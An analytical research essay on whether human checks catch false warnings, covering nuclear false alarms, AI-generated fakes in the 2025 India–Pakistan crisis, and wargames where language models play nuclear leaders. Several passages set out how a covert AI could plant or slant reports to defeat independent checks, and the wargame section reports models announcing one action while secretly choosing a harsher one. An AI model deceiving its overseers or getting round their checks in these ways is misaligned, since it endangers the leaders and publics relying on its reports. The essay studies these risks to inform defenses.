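The warning may have exaggerated a real threat. Israeli leaders were openly threatening Syria, and Western correspondents in Israel expected an attack sooner or later. Eurozine's *1967* describes a policy under Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's chief of staff, of using force to make Syria abandon the Palestinians. One suggestion is that the Soviets had obtained an Israeli contingency plan and passed it on as a plan for immediate action, and another is that Israel planted the story itself to scare the Syrians. Parker could not get Israeli sources to confirm the second.

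The evidence seems to favor a mixture of the last two explanations. The Soviets were wrong about the brigades but had reason to think Israel would attack Syria in some way. This also makes Egypt's reaction to Fawzi's visit a little less strange. Fawzi could establish that there were no brigades at the border, but not that Syria was safe, since the April strikes had come from the air.

### Whether Nasser needed the warning

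If Nasser wanted a confrontation anyway, the false warning was only his excuse. Karsh and colleagues come close to this view, arguing that Arab rejection of Israel's existence made another war a "foregone conclusion" and that Nasser kept escalating because the crisis raised his standing among Arabs. Fawzi also wrote that Nasser and Amer had told him before 1967 that they wanted to use any opportunity to get rid of the UN force.

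Nasser gave conflicting accounts of whether Egypt had planned ahead. On 22 May he told air force officers that Egypt had had no plan before 13 May. On 26 May he told trade unionists that he had been authorized to carry out a plan at the right time, and that the threat to Syria had provided that opportunity. He may have been improvising and later boasted of a plan, or he may have had a plan and concealed it at first.

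The condition of Nasser's army suggests that he was not looking for a war in the spring of 1967. A third of it was tied down in Yemen, and in December 1966 Egypt's director of plans had reported that the country could not confront Israel until those troops were free. The report went to Amer, who apparently did nothing with it. Parker concludes that the Egyptians chose the confrontation knowingly but badly misread their strength and Israel's. *The Politics of Miscalculation in the Middle East* (1994), a review in Middle East Quarterly, explains that Parker's book on the crisis uses "miscalculation" to mean a decision that goes wrong because the people making it failed to foresee the results.

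Even in Karsh's account, the Soviet warning had a considerable effect, because it disrupted the strategy the Arab states had adopted in 1964 of building up their strength for a later war. So Nasser's motives may explain why he went on after 15 May, but not why the army moved on the 14th.

The case weakens the friction argument where it looks strong, in its assumption that catching a falsehood ends the danger. Egypt caught this one within a day or two, but by then it had set off a public troop movement that its audience applauded. If leaders acted visibly before anyone had checked, a threat invented by a covert AI would not need to survive investigation. Exposure also did the source little harm. Ten days after Fawzi's report, Badran was in Moscow asking for weapons. A government could switch off software more easily than it could break with its main arms supplier, though perhaps less easily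 if the software's mistake had led to something popular.

The effect of a false report depends on its timing. The Soviets had spread almost the same story in October 1966, also advising calm, and the main result was probably to encourage Egypt and Syria to sign their pact. By the following May, Nasser had that pact to honor, the April air battle had embarrassed him, and newspapers had reported Eshkol's threat.

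## False alarms that were caught, from 1979 to 2022

Egypt learned within days in 1967 that the warning about Israeli troops was false, but its army had already moved. Nuclear false alarms have ended much better. In the best-known cases since 1979, people recognized the mistake before anyone did something irreversible, sometimes with only minutes to decide. In 2022, real missiles landed in the wrong country in two separate incidents, and neither led to retaliation. This record since 1979 is the best evidence for the friction argument.

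### Two failures at NORAD

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analyzes data from warning satellites and radars and sends the results to other command posts. On 9 November 1979, its displays showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion, because software for testing the computers had somehow put a simulated attack on the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

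*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Jimmy Carter the Pentagon's account of how officers caught the error. Within sixty seconds, staff at the Pentagon's command center and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that the evidence did not fit a real attack. They received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars had found none. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. An emergency conference that included senior officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD's own assessment took eight minutes.

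By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that they had not raised their alert level. But Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had an interest in showing that the system had worked, though he also told Carter that the incident caused him real concern.

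The next serious failure began at about 2:26 am on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines so they could escape if the attack was real. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Submarine-launched missiles then appeared on the Pentagon's display.

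Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the supposed attack followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were seeing different numbers of missiles. The cause was a faulty chip that reportedly cost 46 cents. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip had changed some of the zeros to 2s, and NORAD had no way of seeing what it was sending.

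The response continued even after everyone doubted the warning. A military talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records about half an hour between the first false missile warning and the end of the emergency conference. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. On 6 June engineers reproduced the fault while trying to find it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

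One such warning may have come close to reaching the president. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates placed this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, as does the figure of 2,200, which is made up of 2s and zeros.

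Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. Congress's audit office, the GAO, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both may be right. The officers were a long way from launching anything, but aircraft preparing for war can alarm the other side, and no American safeguard could control how Soviet officers would interpret them. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

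After June, new instructions required SAC's duty officers, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. NORAD also added a display of its outgoing messages and built a separate site for testing software. GAO later found that false events had continued.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a US missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the satellites' command center. His crew found nothing wrong with the equipment or software, but the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm any launch, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He reached this judgment less than five minutes after the alert began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. A commission reportedly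 found later that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Petrov judged the alarm false partly because he thought that a surprise attack was unlikely and that the United States would not start one with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radars, which he trusted more, showed nothing unusual.

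Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks that the many accounts crediting Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger. The computers seem to have sent the alarm up to the General Staff automatically, and Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was prepared to treat it as real. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation. On a warning alone, leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it technically possible to send a launch order but was not itself one. Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) traces the popular version to a mistaken belief that Moscow planned to fire its missiles as soon as it detected an attack.

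If Podvig is right, Petrov matters less to the friction argument, but the argument is stronger because safety did not depend on one sensible man. Podvig also describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognized the order as a mistake.

The Norwegian rocket incident of 25 January 1995 is harder to assess. Scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere, and a Russian early-warning radar detected it. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much bigger than any previously fired from that site.

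In the usual account, officers tracked the rocket for several minutes until they could see it was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal through which Russian leaders would authorize a launch, to talk to his commanders. Podvig doubts this. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials only demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the alarm. It is therefore unclear who dismissed the alarm, how quickly they did it, or how seriously anyone took it.

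### Two stray missiles in 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. The missile had no live warhead. It damaged some property near the town of Mian Channu but killed nobody. Pakistani air defense officers tracked it from Indian territory to the ground, but the flight lasted only about seven minutes, too little time to find out why India had fired it. The real check therefore came afterward, when Pakistan had to decide whether to respond. The missile had not exploded and no second one followed, which made a deliberate attack less likely. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but refrained because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong.

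India did not use the military hotline between the two countries to explain the launch, and it took two days to say publicly that a technical malfunction during maintenance had caused it. It later dismissed three officers for not following procedure. The two governments had agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles.

On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, citing one anonymous American intelligence official. This could have been very serious because Poland belongs to NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also blamed Russia. Poland called an emergency meeting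 of ministers and put some of its forces on higher readiness.

The Pentagon said it could not corroborate the report. Allied governments had their own data on the missile's path. Before dawn Polish time, President Joe Biden said the missile was unlikely to have come from Russia, given its trajectory. Later that day, the Polish president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a Ukrainian air defense missile that had gone astray. The Associated Press withdrew its story.

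The Polish case is the best of the six for the friction argument because there was already a war in neighboring Ukraine and many people expected Russia to do something like this. The check still worked, for reasons that would not always apply. The tracking data did not depend on the news agency, its anonymous source or the Ukrainian government. Allied leaders had strong reasons to avoid a war with Russia, and they had a whole night to investigate, with nobody telling them that more missiles would arrive in ten minutes.

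### Why duplicate safeguards help, and how they fail

Sociologists have argued for decades about how far organizations can prevent such errors from becoming disasters. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, which is why Perrow called them "normal". In a complex system, parts interact in ways that its designers and operators did not expect. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity.

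The high-reliability school, whose members include Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that had avoided disaster for long periods, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. *Organizing for Reliability* attributes their success partly to a culture in which people pay attention to what is happening around them and what they may be missing. The officers who distrusted their displays in 1979 and 1980 are good examples of this attention. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that these findings apply widely to complex, high-risk systems.

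Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying American nuclear forces, including the NORAD alarms. He found more support for Perrow, even though the military had money, discipline and a very strong reason to avoid an accident, all of which should have favored the high-reliability school. He argued that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator had overlooked deeper faults in the design of the warning system. He also thought the same alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political confrontation.

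*The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan's later article about guards at nuclear sites, describes three ways in which adding safeguards can backfire. First, a single cause can disable all the safeguards, which is called common-cause failure. In 1989, for example, an exploding engine in the tail of a DC-10 airliner disabled all three of its hydraulic systems. Second, each guard may become neglectful, assuming that another is watching. Third, people who feel well protected may take greater risks.

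Bunn replies in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that these problems only show that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

During the NORAD alarms, several command posts watched for missiles, but when they all relied on NORAD's messages, the extra posts added little protection against an error at NORAD. Direct data from satellites and radars provided a separate check, and comparing them with NORAD's messages exposed the error most clearly in both years. If a single AI system analyzed the data for NORAD and also prepared the "direct" displays, officers would still have every display but would lose that independent check. A covert AI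 could also show every command post the same plausible attack, avoiding the mistakes that revealed the faulty chip.

Neglect is harder to find in the record, but Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, worried about it after the November alarm. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Operators who see frequent false alarms learn to doubt their equipment, as Petrov did, and may also come to doubt a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the June alarm well could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data.

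### The same warning in a crisis

A sensible officer judges a warning partly by how likely an attack seemed before it arrived. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship:

odds of an attack after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting such a warning if there is an attack, divided by the probability of getting it if there is none. Suppose that a warning is 1,000 times likelier under attack than otherwise. (The numbers here are illustrative.)

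On a quiet day, an officer might put the chance of an attack at one in a million. The warning raises that chance to only about one in a thousand, so it is almost certainly a false alarm.

In a severe crisis, the same officer might start from a probability of one in a hundred, or odds of 1 to 99. The warning multiplies those odds by 1,000, to about 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. The equipment and the officer's reasoning are the same as before, but the warning is now probably true. A starting probability of about one in a thousand is enough for the warning to make an attack more likely than not.

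People are a weaker check on false reports during a crisis, because they have less reason to doubt them. Podvig writes that Soviet officers could dismiss false alarms partly because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early skepticism in November 1979 to low tension between the superpowers. Officers would not have had that reason for doubt during a confrontation.

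Even signs of a malfunction may be less reassuring in a crisis. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) describes how a government could mistake a third party's cyberattack on its nuclear command systems for the first stage of an enemy strike.

An independent check can undo much of a false warning's effect. Suppose the officer in the crisis checks a separate radar that would miss a real attack only once in a thousand times and almost never shows an attack when there is none. If it shows nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 1,000, and the probability drops from 91% to about 1%. SAC's new instructions in 1980 called for roughly this kind of check. But if the radar display depends on the same faulty computer as the warning, it is much weaker evidence, whether or not it shows an attack.

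A leader who believes a warning may still choose not to act on it. Even at 91%, there is about one chance in eleven that the warning is false and a retaliatory strike would start a war. A leader whose forces can survive an attack can wait, as Soviet procedure assumed, but waiting is harder for one who fears losing the missiles on the ground. Podvig notes that recent Russian doctrine explicitly mentions using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data about a missile launch, though the procedures may not have changed.

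This suggests that a covert AI would not have to invent an attack. It could slant routine summaries for weeks to make an attack seem a little more likely, so that an ordinary technical fault would do more harm. But the AI could not know when a fault would occur, and an independent sensor would still help catch a false alarm.

### What survival can show

The absence of a nuclear war does not prove that the checks work, partly because some failures might have left nobody to study them. Even if half of all serious false alarms led to wars that killed everyone, anyone able to count the alarms would find that all of them had been caught.

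This objection can be taken too far, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, including some historians. The absence of nuclear war is therefore still some evidence of safety. Survivors can also see how far each alarm got. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual sensor data and another 147 about possible threats to North America. GAO lists only five times that they moved to the next level, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. They had never convened a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president.

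Two of those five false alarms were unrelated to NORAD's computers. In October 1979 a falling rocket body looked like a submarine-launched missile on radar, and Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 the projected path of a Soviet training missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

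Five serious alarms are too few to show, by count alone, that the risk is low. If each had had a one in three chance of ending in disaster, there would still have been about a 13% chance that all five ended safely. The details are better evidence, since in each case officers found the mistake when a launch would still have required several more decisions. Conventional crises are also useful evidence because people survive them whether or not the checks work. In the Gulf of Tonkin and the Sinai, false reports led to military action.

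The more serious limitation is that most of these alarms came outside an acute crisis. Relations between the superpowers were poor in November 1979 and worse by June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but neither was threatening to attack the other. In 1995 Russia and the United States were on fairly good terms. India and Pakistan had been observing a renewed ceasefire in Kashmir for a year when the BrahMos missile landed. September 1983 was much tenser, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, but there was no confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. False warnings also occurred during that crisis, without causing a launch. Only the missile that landed in Poland arrived during a war, and it did not require a response within minutes.

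## Fabricated news in the India–Pakistan crisis of May 2025

Unlike most nuclear false alarms, the false reports of May 2025 came during a crisis. They spread through India and Pakistan when the two nuclear-armed countries were already firing missiles at each other, and some included AI-generated video. This makes the crisis a good case for studying whether invented news can push governments further into a war.

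### Four days of fighting

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center, reconstructs what followed. Shortly after midnight on 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups, two of them deep in Pakistan's Punjab province. Within hours Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, possibly as many as four. Over the next two nights Pakistan apparently sent waves of drones over northern and western India, and India sent drones against Pakistani air defense radars. On the night of 9 May both sides escalated, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles.

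The two armies' operations chiefs agreed on a ceasefire over their hotline on 10 May, after American diplomacy. Fewer than 200 people had died, many of them in shelling along the de facto border in Kashmir. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) calls the crisis the most severe confrontation between the two countries since their 1971 war.

### What was false, and how much of it involved AI

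On the evening of 8 May a Hindu nationalist account on X announced that the entire port of Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, was in ashes. The post drew 2 million views in four days, according to ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study of false claims on X during the fighting. It never received a Community Note, a correction that X's users write and attach to misleading posts. Other accounts added pictures, and one post that used footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia drew 2.9 million views. At least ten Indian news channels then reported an attack on the port based on such posts. The next day the port's official account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, but the port later said the account had been hacked.

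None of this required AI. Alt News' *The fictional strikes on the Karachi port* found that one picture news sites had used came from a naval drill in 2023 and did not show the aircraft carrier that had supposedly attacked. Another picture showed an Israeli air strike on Gaza in 2020.

On 9 May an anchor on the Hindi channel Times Now Navbharat announced that Indian forces had entered Pakistan, and said it would be a lot of fun if the navy set fire to Karachi port. The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* describes the broadcast and quotes Jency Jacob, managing editor of the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, on how such stories got on air. Jacob said editors used to vet the news before it reached the studio, but anchors now read out what arrives on their own phones.

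The most prominent AI fake altered a December 2024 press conference to show Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025) found that the voice was AI-generated and did not match the lip movements. Several news outlets reported the admission and later deleted their stories (Alt News, *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*). The two most popular copies that ISD found had about 825,000 and 365,000 views, and neither received a Community Note, but a fake video of President Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" received one within a day. ISD suggests that people found the Chaudhry video harder to judge because they knew him less well.

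An official Pakistani government account also posted a fake, a montage that included a clip from the video game Arma III. The montage drew 2.4 million views, and a correction took more than 20 hours to appear.

By ISD's counts, the plane crash, the game clip and a plain sentence about the port each drew more views than any copy of the Chaudhry video. Views are a poor measure of belief, and a convincing admission by an army spokesman may matter more than a picture of a fire. Still, the crisis would have produced a great deal of false news without generative AI. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) examined 437 misleading posts on X, and only 73 carried a Community Note.

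AI was also unreliable for checking these reports. Many users asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether India had destroyed the port or invaded Pakistan. Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, told the Reuters Institute that Grok often gave outdated or invented answers, and that this made the false reports seem more credible.

The fake that reached the highest level of government was a page made to look like Britain's Daily Telegraph. On 15 May Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister and deputy prime minister, told the Senate that the Telegraph had called the Pakistani air force the "undisputed king of the skies", which it had not. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* cites jumbled text and a misspelled web address as signs that the page was made with AI. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn exposed the fake, according to Deccan Herald's *Pak FM cites fake news report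 to praise its air force*.

### Whether any of it changed a decision

There is no good evidence that any of these fabrications changed a military or diplomatic decision. Dar quoted the front page five days after the fighting had ended. He attributed Pakistan's retaliation to a real event, India's strike on the Nur Khan air base near the capital. It "left us with no option but to retaliate," he told Reuters in an interview that BusinessWorld carried. His account may overstate the strike's importance, because Pakistan's military spokesman had already said on the evening of 9 May that India should "take a hit". McClafferty, who interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from both countries, concludes that most of the escalation was deliberate, though each side misread how the other would see its moves.

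This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Officials rarely admit that a fake misled them, and little of what either government knew at the time is public. A better reason to doubt that the Karachi story influenced either government is that both could easily tell it was false, because India knew what its navy was doing and Pakistan could look at the port.

Pakistan's military was probably the source of the falsehood most likely to have affected the crisis. Its spokesmen denied for two days that Pakistan had sent any drones into India. When Indian drones hit Pakistani radars on the morning of 8 May, India described this as a response in kind. But the Pakistani public had heard that Pakistan had sent no drones, so the strikes looked like fresh aggression. The Stimson Center chronology reports that some members of Pakistan's elite complained in private that day that their government should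 already have hit back. If Pakistan did send the drones, its denial put it under pressure to retaliate for a strike that was itself retaliation. Clary found ample evidence that Indian air defenses fired at something on those nights, but no pictures of drone wreckage from the mornings after.

James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argues in a Modern War Institute essay that online rumor can push leaders into actions they would otherwise avoid. His main example is India's 2019 air strike on Pakistan, which followed a bombing in Kashmir that killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops during an election season. He thinks disinformation inflamed the public and led to the strike. The example is weak, because India had a real attack to answer and had also retaliated after a similar attack in 2016. Johnson acknowledges that the effect of such techniques in a nuclear crisis is "empirically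 untested". In 2025, too, the argument in India after the Pahalgam attack was about how to strike back, not whether to, so rumor could have affected only the size of the response.

Rumors frightened and angered people. RNZ (2025) reports that residents of Karachi and Peshawar briefly feared imminent attack, and that false stories fed calls to starve, invade or bomb Pakistan. This mood might have been awkward for a leader who wanted to stop the fighting.

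Many of the false stories were about victories, and those may have made it easier to stop fighting. McClafferty counts face-saving narratives among the things that helped end the conflict. Indians who believed that Karachi port was in ruins had less reason to demand more strikes, as did Pakistanis who believed that a British newspaper had declared their air force dominant. Nobody has measured this effect, and a false report of a massacre would presumably have increased those demands.

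The governments also had channels that did not depend on television. India says it used the military hotline on 7 May to tell Pakistan that it had hit only terrorist sites. India had not used that hotline in 2022 to explain its stray BrahMos missile. Pakistan still regarded the strikes as an escalation and responded, but the hotline was available when both sides wanted a ceasefire. India's government also published corrections of false stories, but several Indian outlets ignored the corrections.

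### The nuclear threat of December 2016

A Pakistani minister had once reacted much more dangerously to a fabricated story. In December 2016, a website called AWD News published a story in which Israel's defense minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Dawn noted that the headline attributed the threat to the defense minister, while the first paragraph attributed it to a former one, Moshe Ya'alon. According to NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences*, Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defense ministry said the story was entirely false, and Asif deleted his post.

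Two years later, analysts at the security company FireEye linked AWD News to an Iranian influence operation, according to The Express Tribune's *Iranian fake news website provoked Khawaja Asif to threaten Israel*. Johnson opens the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (2021) with the incident. A catalytic war is one that a third party sets off between two other powers. There is no evidence that the operation was intended to start a war or to target Asif.

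A crude piece of fabricated text was enough to make a senior Pakistani minister post a nuclear threat, and no official checked the post before he published it. But posting a threat is far short of giving a military order. Israel and Pakistan were also not in a crisis, and their forces were not facing each other. The same post aimed at India during the fighting of May 2025 would have been much harder to pass off as a mistake.

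### Leaders and AI images in 2026

AI fakes were more common in the 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran. The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* found AI-generated visuals in nearly half of the claims its fact-checkers had examined by the 26th day. It also found fewer old clips than in earlier wars. Peter Singer's AI Frontiers essay says that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them.

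Trump said that in March he saw footage of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire and called a general to ask about it. In Tyla's version of the story, the general told him that nobody had fired a bullet at the ship. Trump blamed Iranian AI. The footage he saw may have been AI-generated, but PolitiFact found that one widely shared video of the burning carrier dated from June 2025 and might have come from a video game.

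If Trump's account is accurate, one call to somebody with direct knowledge was enough. But Thairath reports that he also dismissed Iran's explosive "kamikaze boats" as an AI invention, although Reuters had found footage of one attacking an oil tanker at the Iraqi port of Basra. A leader who knows that fakes are common can easily use that as an excuse to reject a true report.

In April several American politicians, including Texas governor Greg Abbott and congressman Mike Lawler, shared an AI-generated picture of an airman whom US forces had rescued in Iran. *Fake AI Photo of F-15 Crew Rescue in Iran Spreads* (2026) reports that Abbott deleted his post after users attached a Community Note, and that Lawler also removed his. The rescue was real, and none of these politicians was in the chain of command, so the mistake mattered little.

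### Reports the public never sees

Many people can challenge a fake that is made public. After Indian media falsely reported the destruction of Karachi port, people living nearby posted pictures of it, and others mocked the headlines by filming themselves drinking tea outdoors, according to Middle East Eye's *Social media erupts after Indian media falsely claims destruction*. Governments can weaken this kind of check. In May 2025 India ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts. It also blocked The Wire, an independent news site, for about a day, until the site removed an article on Pakistan's claim, now supported by good evidence, that it had shot down a French-made jet. A defense analyst says in The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) that the US government effectively told satellite companies that year not to release pictures of the war with Iran.

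A false sentence in a classified briefing has far fewer readers than a false news story, and they aren't allowed to show it to outsiders. The foreign government it concerns doesn't know about it, so it can't deny it the way Israel denied the AWD News story. The readers have better sources than the public, such as Trump's general. Those sources are good for checking whether a ship is on fire, but much less good for finding out what an enemy intends to do tomorrow.

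Rumors can also move from public reports into secret ones. This may have happened with the false intelligence about the Chinese ship, for which a language model apparently drew partly on the internet. Readers of such intelligence may be unable to tell which parts came from the internet.

The clearest example of a report changing policy in May 2025 involves secret intelligence. On 8 May Vice President J. D. Vance said that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". The next morning, according to CNN reporting cited in the Stimson Center chronology, the administration received alarming intelligence, and around noon Vance telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn that a dramatic escalation was likely. The escalation came that night, which suggests that the warning was sound. Clary guesses that the intelligence may have shown preparations to launch missiles or a change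 in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The secret report drew the United States into making peace, but hardly anyone outside the administration could have corrected it if it had been wrong.

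## Experiments with AI models in simulated crises

If a language model had helped write the intelligence that led Vance to call Modi, its effect would have depended on what it tended to recommend in a crisis and how much its readers trusted it. Researchers have studied models' recommendations much more than readers' trust. In most of their experiments, a model plays a national leader, and no human decides whether to follow its recommendations.

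### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

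On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

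Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even a threat, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. The model learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result.

By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. His category also includes two options that only threaten a strategic attack, so the true share may be a little lower. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4 often threatened a strategic attack but never launched one. Opponents backed down after only 4 of 28 uses of nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when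 it was losing.

The models often announced one thing and did another. Their actions matched their announcements in 75% of turns for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50% for Gemini 3 Flash. When little was at stake, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time. But in the middle of the escalation range, where nuclear use begins, 70% of its actions were more severe than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust.

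Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the affected model to consider telling its opponent about the mistake, but no model did, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. India, by contrast, did explain its stray missile in 2022, though slowly. A government that let a model draft its messages might fail to send such a correction, even if nobody intended to withhold it.

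Results differed most between games with and without a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won 100% of its open-ended games against other models but only 33% of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%. GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward in open-ended games, but under a deadline it usually ended up threatening cities or doing something comparably extreme. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it used a nuclear weapon and won, after writing that doing so was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

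In another game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it announced. On the 19th turn, Gemini 3 Flash predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into a strategic attack. Payne is unsure whether GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for restraint to exploit it or had changed its behavior as the deadline approached.

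If deadlines affect advice this much, exaggerating one would be an easy way to slant the advice. A summary could say that an ultimatum expires tonight even though the other government has hinted that it would wait. But it is hard to predict which way the exaggeration would push a decision. In 1962 a false deadline, the supposed new speech by Kennedy, hurried Khrushchev into announcing a settlement.

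### How much the game itself explains

The percentages make the deadline result look stronger than it is. GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games against other models, and eight with deadlines. The scenarios also differed in more than the deadline. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included one whose briefing said that survival required "decisive nuclear action" and another in which the government faced destruction and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

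The scoring also rewarded escalation. A model that made a concession while its opponent attacked would lose territory, so the lack of concessions may partly reflect sensible play.

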